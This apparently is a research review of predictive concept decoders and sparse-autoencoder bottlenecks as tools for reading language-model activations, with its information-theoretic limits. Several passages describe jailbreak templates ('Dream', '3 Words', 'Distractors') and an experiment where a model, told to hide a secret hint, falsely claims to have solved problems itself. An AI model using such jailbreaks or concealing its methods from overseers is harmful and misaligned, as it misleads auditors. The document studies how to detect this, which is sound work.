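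In pretraining, the subject model reads 32 tokens of web text, which contain at most 543 bits. Its activations are a fixed function of that text and the constant header, so they can't contain more information about the passage than the text does, however much memory they take up. The 16 lists that a PCD's decoder receives can hold about 5,200 bits, nearly ten times as much. The bottleneck has enough capacity for the entire input, so if the decoder can't recover the text word for word, the cause is the linear encoder and the training objective.

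### Capacity and useful information

A list reaches its full capacity only if every possible list is equally likely. Real lists carry less because concepts tend to occur together and some are active far more often than others. Capacity also depends little on the quality of the dictionary. If 10,000 of a PCD's concepts died, the choice of 16 would still carry 187 bits, down from 196.

A model's next prediction may depend on only a small fraction of the bits in an activation. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) splits GPT-2 small between two devices and compresses the activations that one sends to the other. At an early split point, 150 bits per token gave the same prediction quality as the uncompressed activations, which take 12,288 bits per token. Later split points needed more bits. This doesn't show that a 150-bit list of readable concepts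 would do as well, because the bits came from a learned compression code.

Some information also fits badly into a short list, whatever the list's capacity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an activation with one strong component along a single direction and the rest spread evenly over $n$ others. TopK easily picks out the strong component but recovers at most about $k \log n / n$ of the rest, or roughly 3% for 16 concepts and 4,096 dimensions. A topic such as oceans may therefore pass through easily, while something the model represents faintly across many directions is mostly lost.

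### Rate and distortion

Information theory treats this as a trade-off between rate, the amount a message carries, and distortion, the error that remains after someone decodes it. For an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Shannon's rate-distortion function is

$$R(D_0) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\ \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})] \le D_0} I(x;\hat{x}) ,$$

the fewest bits about $x$ that any code must pass on to keep the average error below $D_0$. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, adapt this to SAEs by using the average number of active concepts as the rate and the squared reconstruction error as the distortion.

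The measure of distortion determines which information counts as useful. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes two nested compression problems. The network compresses its input to perform well on its task, and the SAE then compresses the network's activations so that they can be reconstructed. For a PCD, the natural measure of distortion is the decoder's prediction loss. A concept list that looks inefficient by one of these measures may be efficient by another.

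Rate and distortion do not measure whether the concepts are readable, so Mencattini and colleagues add a third quantity, polysemanticity. This is the average of $1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)$ over the dictionary, where $\hat{v}_i$ is a learned direction and the $v_\ell$ are the true ones. It is zero when every learned concept matches a single true concept.

Suppose a recipe contains both salt and pepper, and the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. A one-entry list of pure concepts can include only one of them, which leaves an error of 1. A single mixed concept halfway between the two directions can rebuild the activation exactly, but its polysemanticity is 0.5. Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate or distortion. In a small simulation, training rotated an SAE's nearly pure concepts into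 mixtures because this reduced the error.

Shortening the list can make its labels harder to write, most likely for concepts that often occur together. Auto-interp scores may not reveal this problem. Mencattini and colleagues tested common measures of polysemanticity on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2, and none clearly behaved as their theory requires. Auto-interp did worse than much simpler measures.

### Description length

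If short lists were the only goal, the best dictionary would be enormous. With a separate concept for every possible activation, each list would need one entry, but the dictionary would be a lookup table that explains nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid this by also counting the cost of naming each entry. They imagine sending a friend the lists for many activations, followed by the dictionary needed to rebuild them. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so with enough activations the lists make up nearly all of the message. If each score takes $B$ bits, the length of each list is at most about

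$$k\,(B + \log_2 m) .$$

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active concepts ($k$) for the same reconstruction error, but identifying each concept takes more bits ($\log_2 m$ for a dictionary of $m$ concepts). Among dictionaries with equal error, the best is the one that gives the shortest message.

An SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has 25,000 concepts, of which about 65 are active per token. Naming the active concepts and giving each a 7-bit score takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for the raw activation at the same precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one concept for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits for it, but they multiplied the 1,999 bits for the concept's name by the 7 bits for its score. Their formula adds the two, which gives only 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest message, but it explains only 93% of the variance,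 whereas the other two codes lose nothing.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest message learned concepts that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with more active concepts and smaller dictionaries learned concepts closer to dots, and those with fewer active concepts and larger dictionaries learned concepts closer to whole digits. Strokes are arguably the most useful, because they recur in many digits and a person can recognise them.

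Description length also helps decide when a combined concept is worth having. Suppose that "blue" and "square" each apply to 10% of inputs, independently. Encoding them as two separate concepts takes an average of 0.94 bits per input. Replacing them with "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue" shortens the average list from 0.20 entries to 0.19, but takes slightly more information, 0.95 bits. If 8% of inputs are instead both blue and square, the three concepts take only 0.69 bits, compared with 0.94 for the two separate ones, so combining them is worthwhile. If we counted only active concepts, we would choose the combination in both cases.

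### Reconstruction error at different sizes

Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs depends on $m$ and $k$. For GPT-4 activations, they fitted

$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln m - 0.042 \ln k \ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k} ,$$

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. The second term is a floor that doesn't depend on the dictionary size. The formula gives these values:

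| Active concepts | Error, 32,768 concepts | Error, 1,048,576 concepts | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Enlarging the dictionary reduces error much more per bit than lengthening the list. Expanding the dictionary to a million concepts adds 80 bits to the choice of 16 and lowers the error from 0.52 to 0.41. Quadrupling the list to 64 adds 468 bits, plus the bits for the extra scores, and lowers the error only to 0.43. But someone has to train and label a million concepts, and many of them may stop activating. The formula also stops applying when $k$ gets close to the number of dimensions, and its coefficients are for GPT-4, so they would be different for a PCD's subject model.

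More recent models show similar diminishing returns. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), SAEs with 8,192 concepts on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model left a residual of 0.28 with 32 active concepts, 0.24 with 64, and 0.22 with 128.

Even a low reconstruction error can correspond to a large loss of ability. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of their 16-million-concept SAE into GPT-4, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

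### The unexplained remainder

The error in an SAE's reconstruction is partly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and usually far more of the variance in its size. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

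By contrast, the part that a linear function couldn't predict stayed roughly constant in size in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionary grew, though it shrank when more concepts were active. An SAE trained on this part reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable concepts than one trained on the predictable part. It still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size. If Engels and colleagues are right that this pattern continues, a larger dictionary alone won't recover everything that a list of 16 concepts leaves out.

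Nobody knows exactly why the floor exists. Shi and colleagues note that training for sparsity can leave some structure out of the reconstruction even when the optimisation succeeds, and that imperfect fitting adds further errors. A large remainder is therefore weak evidence about how many concepts are missing from the dictionary.

### The same budget for every token

TopK gives every token the same number of concepts. A comma may need only two or three, so TopK fills the rest of the list with weak matches, whose labels look just like those of the strong ones. At a token where the model combines several facts about a legal dispute, TopK may drop concepts that score much higher than anything on the comma's list. Gao and colleagues call the fixed number "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to fix the average number of concepts per token.

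Letting tokens share a budget of concepts would add very little capacity. If each of 16 tokens has its own list of 16 concepts, the choice of concepts carries 3,132 bits. If the tokens could divide the same 256 places in any way, the choice would carry 3,180 bits, or 1.5% more, and the reader would still have 256 labels to check.

BatchTopK allows this by selecting the strongest concepts across a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU by giving each concept its own threshold. Adding a threshold only after training is less effective. When Gao and colleagues tried this on SAEs trained with TopK, it worked as well as TopK up to the $k$ used in training, but worse beyond it. Training on two list lengths at once, with the loss $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$, almost removed the difference.

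### Concepts that disappear in a paraphrase

A longer list rebuilds the activation better, but its last entries may not be reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether concepts stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They define the sensitivity of concept $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\ \Pr_{x' \sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x') = 1\right] ,$$

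where $A_i(x) = 1$ means that the concept is active on text $x$, and $x'$ is a paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and people checked them.

The SAEs were trained on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, using three random seeds for each combination. The table shows the results for rare concepts, defined as those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. A near-tie means that the last concept on the list scored less than 0.01 above the first one left out.

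| Active concepts | Sensitivity of rare concepts | Texts with a near-tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Dictionary size made almost no difference. In the largest dictionary, reconstruction error, the usual measure, fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, but the rare concepts became less stable.

The cause appears to be crowding at the cutoff. With 128 active concepts, those closest to the cutoff (average rank 120) disappeared in 94% of paraphrases, while those furthest above it (average rank 10) disappeared in 0.6%. This suggests that a longer list mostly adds unreliable entries at the bottom, rather than making the top entries less reliable. Thresholds don't avoid the problem. In a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2, 62% of the concepts nearest their thresholds disappeared, compared with 1.5% of those furthest away.

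Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried to repair this during training. For each concept $i$ active on the original text, they added the penalty

$$\lambda\left[\gamma - \left(a_i(x') - B(x')\right)\right]_+ ,$$

where $a_i(x')$ is the concept's score on the paraphrase, $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, and $\gamma$ is a small margin. The subscript plus sets negative values to zero. The penalty pushes the concept back above its closest competitors. On texts that had played no part in choosing the method, it raised the sensitivity of rare concepts from 46.7% to 55.5% with almost no effect on reconstruction. It gained only 1.7 points on a Qwen model and nothing on Gemma. A simpler penalty that widened the gap at the cutoff for every text quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare concepts less stable.

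A PCD's list of 16 should have fewer near-ties than these. But the average PCD concept is active on only 0.05% of tokens, a tenth of the lowest rate in the study, so the results provide little evidence about most of its dictionary. The study also averaged activations over each text before comparing them, whereas a PCD makes a new list at every token.

### Certifying a reconstruction

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) tests whether a sparse reconstruction preserves the subject model's predictions. The paper calls this faithfulness, but the term covers only the average quality of the output, not what any single concept means or causes.

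Their method replaces the activation at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and lets the rest of the model run as usual. They first use a calibration set to collect a pool $G$ of every concept that appears on some list. Then they take $N$ new passages and measure the average loss $\hat{R}(h_G)$ of the altered model using only concepts in the pool, the average absolute change in loss $\hat{\epsilon}$ caused by the reconstruction, and the share $\hat{\eta}$ of passages that need a concept outside the pool. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the original model's true average loss $R(M)$ satisfies

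$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h_G) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}\right) .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the range of the loss, about 17 bits for Llama. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep the loss finite by mixing the model's predictions equally with random guessing. The last term allows for sampling error and shrinks as $N$ grows. They count the certificate as informative if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama.

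For Llama-3-8B with 64 active concepts and 10,000 passages, the bound is 7.92 bits at layer 30 and worse at other layers. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits. The last column shows the bound with unlimited data.

| Layer | Loss with reconstruction | Same top prediction as the original | Bound, unlimited data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
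| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

No amount of data would make the certificate informative at layers 4 to 16. This is discouraging for a bottleneck at layer 15, but these SAEs normally use 192 active concepts, and cutting them to 64 after training probably made the reconstructions worse. GPT-2 showed much less variation between layers.

Shorter lists also need more data. A stricter version of the bound has to hold for every possible pool of the same size. For Llama's layer 30, it first became informative at about 1,000 passages with 128 active concepts, 61,000 with 32, and 774,000 with 16. For GPT-2 with 16 active concepts, it took only about 4,000 passages.

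The certificate is of limited use because measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter bound, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. The bound also counts the damage from reconstruction twice, once in $\hat{R}(h_G)$ and again in $\hat{\epsilon}$. Beating random guessing over 128,000 tokens is a very low standard, and an average can hide rare failures. The measured change in loss, 0.92 bits at layer 30, is more informative than whether the certificate passes. A PCD doesn't reconstruct the activation, so applying this test to one would first require training a map from its concepts back to activations.

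### What longer lists cost the reader

Raising $k$ takes little extra computation, but each added concept gives a person another label to check at every token. At 16 concepts per token, a 50-token message has up to 800 entries, or about 16,000 words of labels. At 64 concepts per token, that rises to about 64,000 words. Many labels repeat, which reduces the reading, but each repeat can have a different score.

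Longer lists also bring diminishing returns. In a PCD's dictionary, choosing a seventeenth concept adds about 11 bits, while choosing a sixty-fifth adds about 9. The later entries are likely to be the least stable.

Reading every label may still not be enough, because the decoder can learn what combinations of concepts imply. Sixteen concepts form 120 pairs, and 64 form 2,016. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people can follow an explanation only if they can understand each of its concepts separately, since there are too many combinations to hold in memory. PCD training doesn't ensure that concepts can be understood separately. An interface could show only the few highest-scoring labels, but the decoder would still receive all 16 concepts, so its answer could depend on one the reader never saw.

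## What happens to the answers when the bottleneck is tightened or removed?

Limiting the decoder to 16 concepts per token makes its answers much worse on some tasks and no worse on others, and the drop in performance generally shrinks as the PCD trains on more web text. Huang and colleagues tested this with questions about users, jailbreaks, secret hints, and concepts injected into the activations. The expected answer was known in each case, so the scores measure whether answers accurately describe what the subject model represents, but not whether they accurately describe what drives its behaviour.

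### Changing the bottleneck after training

Huang and colleagues trained the main PCD in these experiments on 72 million tokens, with a bottleneck of $k = 16$ concepts. Without retraining, they changed the bottleneck only while asking questions. In some tests they let 32 or 64 concepts through, and in others they removed the bottleneck by skipping the encoder and giving the decoder the raw activation. They didn't test fewer than 16 concepts.

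All of these changes give the decoder inputs unlike those it trained on. If the columns of $W_{\text{emb}}$ were perpendicular and all scores were equal, the sum of 32 concepts would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the sum of the first 16, and the sum of 64 would have a similarity of 0.5. The real similarities are probably higher, because concepts further down the list have lower scores, but using 64 concepts still changes the input more than using 32.

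A raw activation is even less like the decoder's training inputs, so it's surprising that the decoder can read one at all. The initialisation may help, because $W_{\text{emb}}$ starts as the transpose of $W_{\text{enc}}$, whose rows are random unit vectors. At initialisation, $\mathcal{E}(a)$ has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to $a$, while two unrelated vectors of the same dimension typically have a similarity of about 0.016. The training objective doesn't enforce this similarity, but some of it may remain after training.

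The main baseline is LatentQA, named after the method of Pan and colleagues. It has the same decoder architecture as a PCD but no encoder, and it reads raw activations throughout training. Once the bottleneck is removed, a PCD has the same architecture as LatentQA and differs only in how its decoder was trained.

The table compares the PCD with 16 concepts to the same PCD with no bottleneck, both after 72 million tokens of pretraining.

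| Test | 16 concepts against no bottleneck | Progress of the 16-concept version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User attributes | Better | Level with LatentQA from 36 million tokens |
| Jailbreaks ("3 Words") | Less than a third of the score | Little success before 72 million |
| Secret hints | Worse | Little success before 72 million |
| Injected concepts | About equal | Improved with more pretraining |

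### User attributes

Huang and colleagues finetuned the decoder on 78 of the 80 SynthSys attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. Half of the finetuning data was still web text, to keep the decoder from forgetting its pretraining. The test questions were multiple choice. One asked whether the assistant was assuming a particular gender, with the options female, male, non-binary and none of the above.

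The PCD did poorly compared with LatentQA until it caught up at 36 million pretraining tokens. Removing the bottleneck at test time improved accuracy for a PCD pretrained on 18 million tokens and reduced it for those pretrained on 36 or 72 million. Accuracy without the bottleneck levelled off after 18 million tokens, while accuracy with it continued to rise.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the encoder got better at passing on relevant information, which is probably true. The decoder may also have become so specialised in the encoder's output that it had more trouble reading raw activations. This could explain why removing the bottleneck started to hurt, but not why accuracy with the bottleneck kept improving. Moreover, on the secret-hint task, the version without a bottleneck also improved with pretraining.

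However, this test isn't very demanding for a bottleneck. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, and the decoder receives a separate list for every token of the user's message. The held-out attributes also aren't very different from the training ones. For example, SynthSys includes marital status and employment, which both correlate with age.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate 50 harmful requests of about three words each, and inserted them into templates for three known attacks. "Distractors" hides the request among harmless tasks, and "Dream" places it inside a story. "3 Words" splits the request into single words and assigns them to different characters in a game. For each prompt, they sampled replies from the subject model until GPT-5-mini judged that one had complied.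 They dropped the few prompts that failed ten times.

As in the earlier counterfeiting example, the decoder read activations only from the prompt. It answered five times per prompt, each time in one short sentence. GPT-5-mini counted an answer as "aware" only if it explicitly mentioned the full harmful action. Refusals, instructions for carrying out the action, and answers that mentioned only the game or the dream didn't count.

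Huang and colleagues also asked the subject model itself the question, either about its own previous reply or about a transcript of someone else's conversation. They showed the harmful reply in some prompts and hid it in others, because the model sometimes refused to discuss a visible reply and sometimes responded to the jailbreak again when the reply was hidden.

The results varied a lot between attacks. On Dream, 50% of answers from the PCD with 16 concepts showed awareness of the harmful action, while every other method scored below 30%. With about 50 prompts, a score of 50% has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the PCD probably did better, but it is uncertain by how much. On 3 Words, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the PCD's score. Allowing 32 concepts also increased awareness, but allowing 64 sometimes reduced it.

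The strict grading may exaggerate how much the bottleneck hurts performance on 3 Words. If the decoder recovers each of the three words independently with probability $p$, it names the full action with probability $p^3$, which is 3% when $p$ is 0.3, 13% when $p$ is 0.5, and 34% when $p$ is 0.7. Tripling the score requires only a 44% increase in $p$. A bottleneck that loses a moderate amount of information about each word could therefore eliminate most of the score.

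The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. Huang and colleagues describe awareness on 3 Words as emerging at around 72 million tokens, but the score would have stayed near zero for most of training even if $p$ had been rising all along. Counting how many of the three words each answer contains would show whether $p$ rose gradually or suddenly.

A high score also doesn't mean that the decoder can predict whether the subject model will comply. The decoder reads activations from before the reply, and Huang and colleagues resampled replies until one was harmful, so for some prompts the same activations may also have preceded a refusal. A decoder that always named the harmful request in the prompt would get a perfect score even if it had no information about which requests succeed. A direct test would be to add prompts that the model reliably refuses and ask the decoder what the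 model will do.

### Secret hints

Huang and colleagues next needed questions that the subject model could answer only with help. They used 50 questions about large primes, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th, and confirmed that the model hadn't memorised the answers. They then added each answer to the user's message as a "top-secret shortcut", with an instruction to pretend to have worked it out. With this hint, the model answered correctly.

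Huang and colleagues gave the decoder the activations from the user's message and asked it whether the assistant was using any shortcuts. They collected ten answers per question, or 500 for each method. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer disclosed the hint or claimed that the model had found the number legitimately. An answer that mentioned a lookup table, for example, counted as a claim that the model had solved the problem.

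The PCD without a bottleneck disclosed the hint most often, and LatentQA was a close second. Every version of the PCD improved with pretraining, but the version with 16 concepts had little success until it had trained on 72 million tokens.

The subject model did much worse than the decoder when asked directly, and tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. But this is a weak baseline, because the conversation still contained the instruction to hide the hint, and the model may have followed it while still representing the hint. The comparison matters to an auditor, who would like a method that works on a model instructed to conceal something, but it doesn't show that the decoder has better access to the information than the model does.

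Some of the decoder's answers also stay very close to the prompt. One mentions a "top-secret shortcut" and a recommendation to pretend that the assistant found the answer itself, both from the user's message. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of readers without a bottleneck to recovering nearby text in this way, which it calls text inversion. If the decoder is doing text inversion here, the score measures how much of the wording gets through the bottleneck, not whether the decoder can tell that the model used the hint.

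Asking the decoder about the same 50 questions without the hint would be a useful control, since the question about shortcuts is leading and some decoders might answer yes whether or not the hint is present. The experiment is also narrow despite its 500 answers, because the prompts differ only in their numbers and describe essentially one situation.

### Injected concepts

In the fourth experiment, the decoder couldn't succeed by recovering the text, because the user's message was just "Hi." Huang and colleagues injected the same concepts as in their comparison of dictionary labels, but this time tested whether the decoder could name them. The 58 concepts, such as trumpets, betrayal and volcanoes, came from Lindsey's earlier work on whether Claude models can detect concepts injected into their own activations.

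For each concept, GPT-5-mini wrote two short passages with similar wording, one that hinted at the concept and one that didn't. Huang and colleagues used the difference between the subject model's activations on the two passages as the concept's direction and added it to the activations for the greeting with a strength of 3. They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. GPT-5-mini rated each of ten answers per concept as directly relevant, related or unrelated.

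PCDs named the injected concept much more often than LatentQA or the subject model did, although they had never trained on altered activations. The 16-concept version improved with pretraining until it matched the version with no bottleneck.

The judge's grading was fairly lenient. When the concept was trumpets, an answer listing music theory, musical instruments, trumpets, guitars and drums counted as directly relevant because it included trumpets. An answer about space and astronomy counted as related to satellites. Other answers missed the concept completely. For "dog", the decoder answered that the assistant was thinking about the concept of a virtual assistant.

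The subject model's poor performance is not very informative. Even Claude Opus 4 succeeded only around 20% of the time in Lindsey's experiments, and *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* did not find the ability in a Llama model about 50 times the size of the one used here. LatentQA is a better comparison, because it received the same activations and question as the PCD.

### Why the cost depends on the task

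The bottleneck seems to do the least harm when the answer lies along one strong direction. In the simplified activation from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, which has 4,096 directions, the strong component ranks among the top 16 once it is about 5% as long as everything else combined. An injected concept probably clears this threshold easily if the dictionary has a matching concept.

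The decoder needs more specific information for the jailbreak and hint tasks. To get credit on 3 Words, it has to identify three particular words at different places in a prompt of roughly 150 words. A concept for "violence" or "finance" helps it recognise the topic but may not be enough for it to name the action. The length of the concept list is unlikely to be the whole problem, since each token has its own list with room for 16 concepts.

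The encoder can lose such details either because the relevant concept ranks below sixteenth or because the dictionary does not contain it. Allowing 32 concepts increased jailbreak awareness, so at least some useful concepts ranked just below the cutoff. If accuracy improved only when the bottleneck was removed, a gap in the dictionary would be more likely. The decline at 64 concepts is harder to interpret. The extra concepts may have been useless, or they may have been informative but made the decoder's input too unfamiliar, which is the explanation Huang and colleagues give.

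More pretraining should help with both problems, since it can improve the dictionary and teach the encoder which concepts to include. It helped the 16-concept version most. Huang and colleagues trained on up to 144 million tokens, but their tests of answers stop at 72 million because they chose that PCD for the interpretability of its concepts. Interpretability scores were levelling off at 144 million tokens, but the decoder's answers might have continued to improve, as its prediction loss did. Testing the larger run on 3 Words and secret hints would take little compute and would show whether they did.

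### Training with a bottleneck and testing without one

Most surprisingly, a PCD whose bottleneck was removed at test time outperformed LatentQA, which has no bottleneck. It did substantially better on jailbreaks, better on injected concepts, and slightly better on secret hints. The two systems have the same architecture and trained on the same data. Both read raw activations at test time, but only LatentQA had done so in training.

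This advantage didn't extend to user attributes, where the PCD with 16 concepts only matched LatentQA after 36 million tokens, and removing the bottleneck made the PCD worse. Training with a bottleneck may therefore help mainly on questions unlike the finetuning data.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck forces the decoder to pay attention to more granular concepts. There are other plausible explanations:

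- The bottleneck may act as a form of regularisation. During pretraining, the encoder passes on only a fragment of each activation, and which fragment it passes on changes as it learns. A decoder that has learned to cope with incomplete and shifting inputs may also cope better with unusual ones.
- It may discourage copying. LatentQA can improve its predictions by recovering the exact words of the middle passage and continuing from there. If a short concept list makes this harder, the PCD's decoder has to rely more on the general meaning. This is almost the opposite of the explanation based on granular concepts.
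- The difference may come from $W_{\text{emb}}$, the trainable input layer that LatentQA lacks, and have little to do with sparsity.

Some evidence suggests that the input format matters. Bauer and colleagues found that Activation Oracles based on Qwen3-8B did much worse when the activation replaced a token's embedding than when it was added after the second layer, although they didn't run a formal comparison. Increasing the strength of the injected activation alone improved the score on their hallucination test from 79% to 85%. LatentQA might therefore do better with different settings.

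The cleanest control would be to train a PCD with both matrices but without TopK. If it did as well as the ordinary PCD after the encoder was removed, sparsity wouldn't be responsible for the advantage. To compare the first two explanations with the one about granular concepts, we could test how accurately both decoders reproduce the input text from raw activations. If the PCD decoder was more accurate, that would support the idea that it attends to finer details. If it was less accurate but still answered better, that would suggest that it relies on meaning.

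If the advantage is real, a designer could train with the bottleneck and remove it for difficult questions, but the reader would then lose the list of concepts that was supposed to support the answer. A compromise would be to ask each question with and without the bottleneck, and to treat a claim that appears only without it as a lead to investigate, because the concept list can't support that claim.

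### Uncertainties that affect all four experiments

Changing $k$ only at test time can't show how a PCD would perform if it had trained with a longer list. Huang and colleagues also describe the effects of training with more concepts inconsistently. In the main text, they report that preliminary experiments found no improvement. In the appendix, they write that more concepts may bring small gains but make the system harder for people to interpret, yet they describe the gains in a caption there as gains in interpretability. Both could be true if individual concepts became slightly easier to label while the reader had more of them to check. Most of the experiments in that appendix used only 18 million tokens and measured the concepts, not the answers. It is still unknown whether a PCD trained with 32 concepts would answer better.

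The jailbreak scores are also somewhat inflated. Answers depended on how the question was phrased, so Huang and colleagues tried three wordings and reported the best score for each method and jailbreak. If all three wordings had a true score of 30%, random variation over 50 prompts could raise the best observed score by about 5 points. This applies to every method, so it affects the comparisons less than the absolute numbers. But an auditor who doesn't already know the right answer couldn't choose the best wording this way.

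A language model graded the three experiments with open-ended answers. Bauer and colleagues found such judges noisy, and several of their own measures were sensitive to wording. They also found that a model's answer probabilities can contain information that its answers don't reveal. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an Activation Oracle got 50% of yes-or-no questions right, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". When they instead ranked the examples by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No", a positive example ranked above a negative one 83% of the time. The PCD's late success on secret hints could partly reflect a change in its tendency to say yes. Measuring the probability of each answer would help check this.

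Repeated sampling can make individual answers more reliable. In another test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle identified a secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. Among cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but these made up only 19.4% of all cases. Huang and colleagues collected five or ten answers per prompt in the case studies, so the same filter would be easy to apply to a PCD. It might work less well there, since a decoder could misread a misleading list of concepts the same way each time.

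All the results come from one subject model with 8 billion parameters, read at one layer. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication and no test of a PCD on a larger model. It isn't obvious whether the bottleneck would degrade answers more or less in a larger model. Activations in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model have 16,384 entries, four times as many as in the subject model, so 16 concepts might leave out more. But the decoder would also be a more capable model and might infer more from the same list. According to a reply in the comments on *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, the team is building a dataset of tasks for evaluating interpretability assistants, which would make such comparisons easier.

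## Does the decoder report the model's state or its own knowledge?

The decoder in a PCD is a full language model, so it can answer a question correctly without using the concepts it receives, either because it already knows the answer or because it guesses it from the wording of the question. It may also recover the user's text from the activations and answer from that. Even when correct, such answers add nothing to what the prompt already shows about the subject model. In this section, "faithful" means true of what the subject model represents.

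It is hard to spot when the decoder is reporting its own knowledge, because it starts as a copy of the subject model. If someone asks which currency the subject model associates with New Zealand, the decoder can give its own answer and will nearly always be right. The two models differ mainly when someone has finetuned the subject model or when a prompt has led it to do something unusual, and these are the situations auditors care about most.

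### Answers from the text alone

Li and colleagues started with questions from earlier evaluations of verbalisers. Each question is about a fact related to a short passage. For example, the passage mentions New Zealand's fifty-cent coin and the question is about the country's official currency. They tested LatentQA, which reads the activations of every token, and Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret it. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the passage and the question, with no activations.

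| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over six kinds of question. The scoring even put the text-only model at a disadvantage, because the right answer had to appear in the first 20 tokens and that model's answers were wordier. LatentQA beat the text-only model on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% on Llama), but did worse on others. If a model can pass a test without activations, a verbaliser passing the same test is not evidence that it read anything beyond the text.

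A verbaliser never receives the text directly, so Li and colleagues also checked whether the text could be recovered from activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct passages from layer-15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model and layer that Huang and colleagues used for their PCD. Reconstructions from every token's activations were almost word for word. Those from a single activation kept the general shape but got details wrong, such as changing a film's release date from May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003. An ordinary Llama model that read the full reconstructions and answered the same questions averaged 0.64 again. Text inversion plus general knowledge is therefore enough to explain LatentQA's average score, although this doesn't prove that LatentQA works that way.

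The wording of the question also affects the answer. When Li and colleagues added to the New Zealand question that the currency must be the shekel, LatentQA answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". When they only suggested the forint, it correctly answered the New Zealand dollar. Verbalisers were more likely to reject a false suggestion about a well-known country, such as the United States, than about a less familiar one, as one would expect if a verbaliser compares the suggestion with its own knowledge.

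### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the subject model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 invented people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite food. They finetuned the subject model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then gave it only the words "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the verbaliser about that person.

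The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit stereotypes about the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, even the countries and foods are made up, so Thexyx Wyryx comes from Lumina and likes Braiseroast. The table gives LatentQA's accuracy on Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

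| What the subject model learned | Extra training for the verbaliser | Answer that counts as correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original facts | None | The learned fact | 33% |
| Shuffled facts | None | The learned fact | 4% |
| Shuffled facts | None | The stereotyped fact | 40% |
| Fantasy facts | None | The learned fact | 0% |
| Fantasy facts | Fantasy facts | The learned fact | 24% |
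| Nothing | Fantasy facts | The fantasy fact | 27% |

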